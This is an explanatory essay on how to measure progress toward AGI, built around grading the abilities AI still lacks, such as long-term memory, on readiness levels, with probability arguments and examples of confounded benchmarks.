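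*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) helps explain the gap. Schaal scored 19,000 job tasks on features that should make them easier or harder to automate, such as how much data exists and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. Management, science and engineering jobs were the most exposed to AI, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs the least. The index is theoretical and doesn't measure what robots have done, but it suggests that a definition of AGI that includes manual work is harder to meet for reasons that better office software won't remove.

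### Grading missing abilities one at a time

A more modest proposal is to grade the abilities that AI still lacks rather than AGI itself. Long-term memory is a good candidate. Khoja and Hiscott explain that current models are "frozen" after training, so they can't properly learn from experience in use. A model can keep recent work in its context, the text it can consider at once, but that isn't practical over weeks or months. One possible solution is to keep updating the model itself.

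Engineers could agree on tests for continual learning much more easily than on tests for AGI. At level 4, a model might learn a new skill in the laboratory and still have it a week later, without losing older skills. At level 6, it might learn a simulated job over several months as well as a new employee would. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott described ideas for solving the problem but no working solution for leading models, which would put the technology then at about level 2 or 3. A funder or a regulator could learn something definite from such a rating.

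The main objection is that nobody knows whether the list of missing abilities is complete. Suppose experts name four, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready within five years. The chance that all four are ready is 41%. If the system also needs a fifth ability that nobody has thought of, with an independent 50% chance of being ready by then, the chance that all five are ready is about 20%.

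An item on the list of missing abilities can also be wrong. Models used to do badly on a visual test of reasoning, probably because of weak vision rather than weak reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the same problems as text, and beat most people. On another set of puzzles, just enlarging the pictures made models do much worse. Researchers who had tried to raise the scores by improving the models' reasoning would probably have been working on the wrong problem.

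Even an incomplete list of necessary abilities sets an upper limit on AGI's readiness level. If long-term memory is necessary and is at level 3, AGI can't be above level 3. Adding a forgotten ability to the list can lower this limit but never raise it. The argument fails only if the ability isn't necessary, which is possible. A model that keeps good notes might do most office jobs without the kind of memory people have. It could then reach level 5 on the office-work scale while its long-term memory was still at level 3.

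Researchers could test a list of abilities by collecting failures from real work and checking whether a listed ability would have prevented each one. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the pilot experiment seems to fit metacognition, which Burnell and colleagues list but Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat as a separate domain. The list is incomplete if many failures fit nothing on it. A list that covers nearly all of them is probably good enough for the jobs in the test, though an untried job could still reveal a gap.
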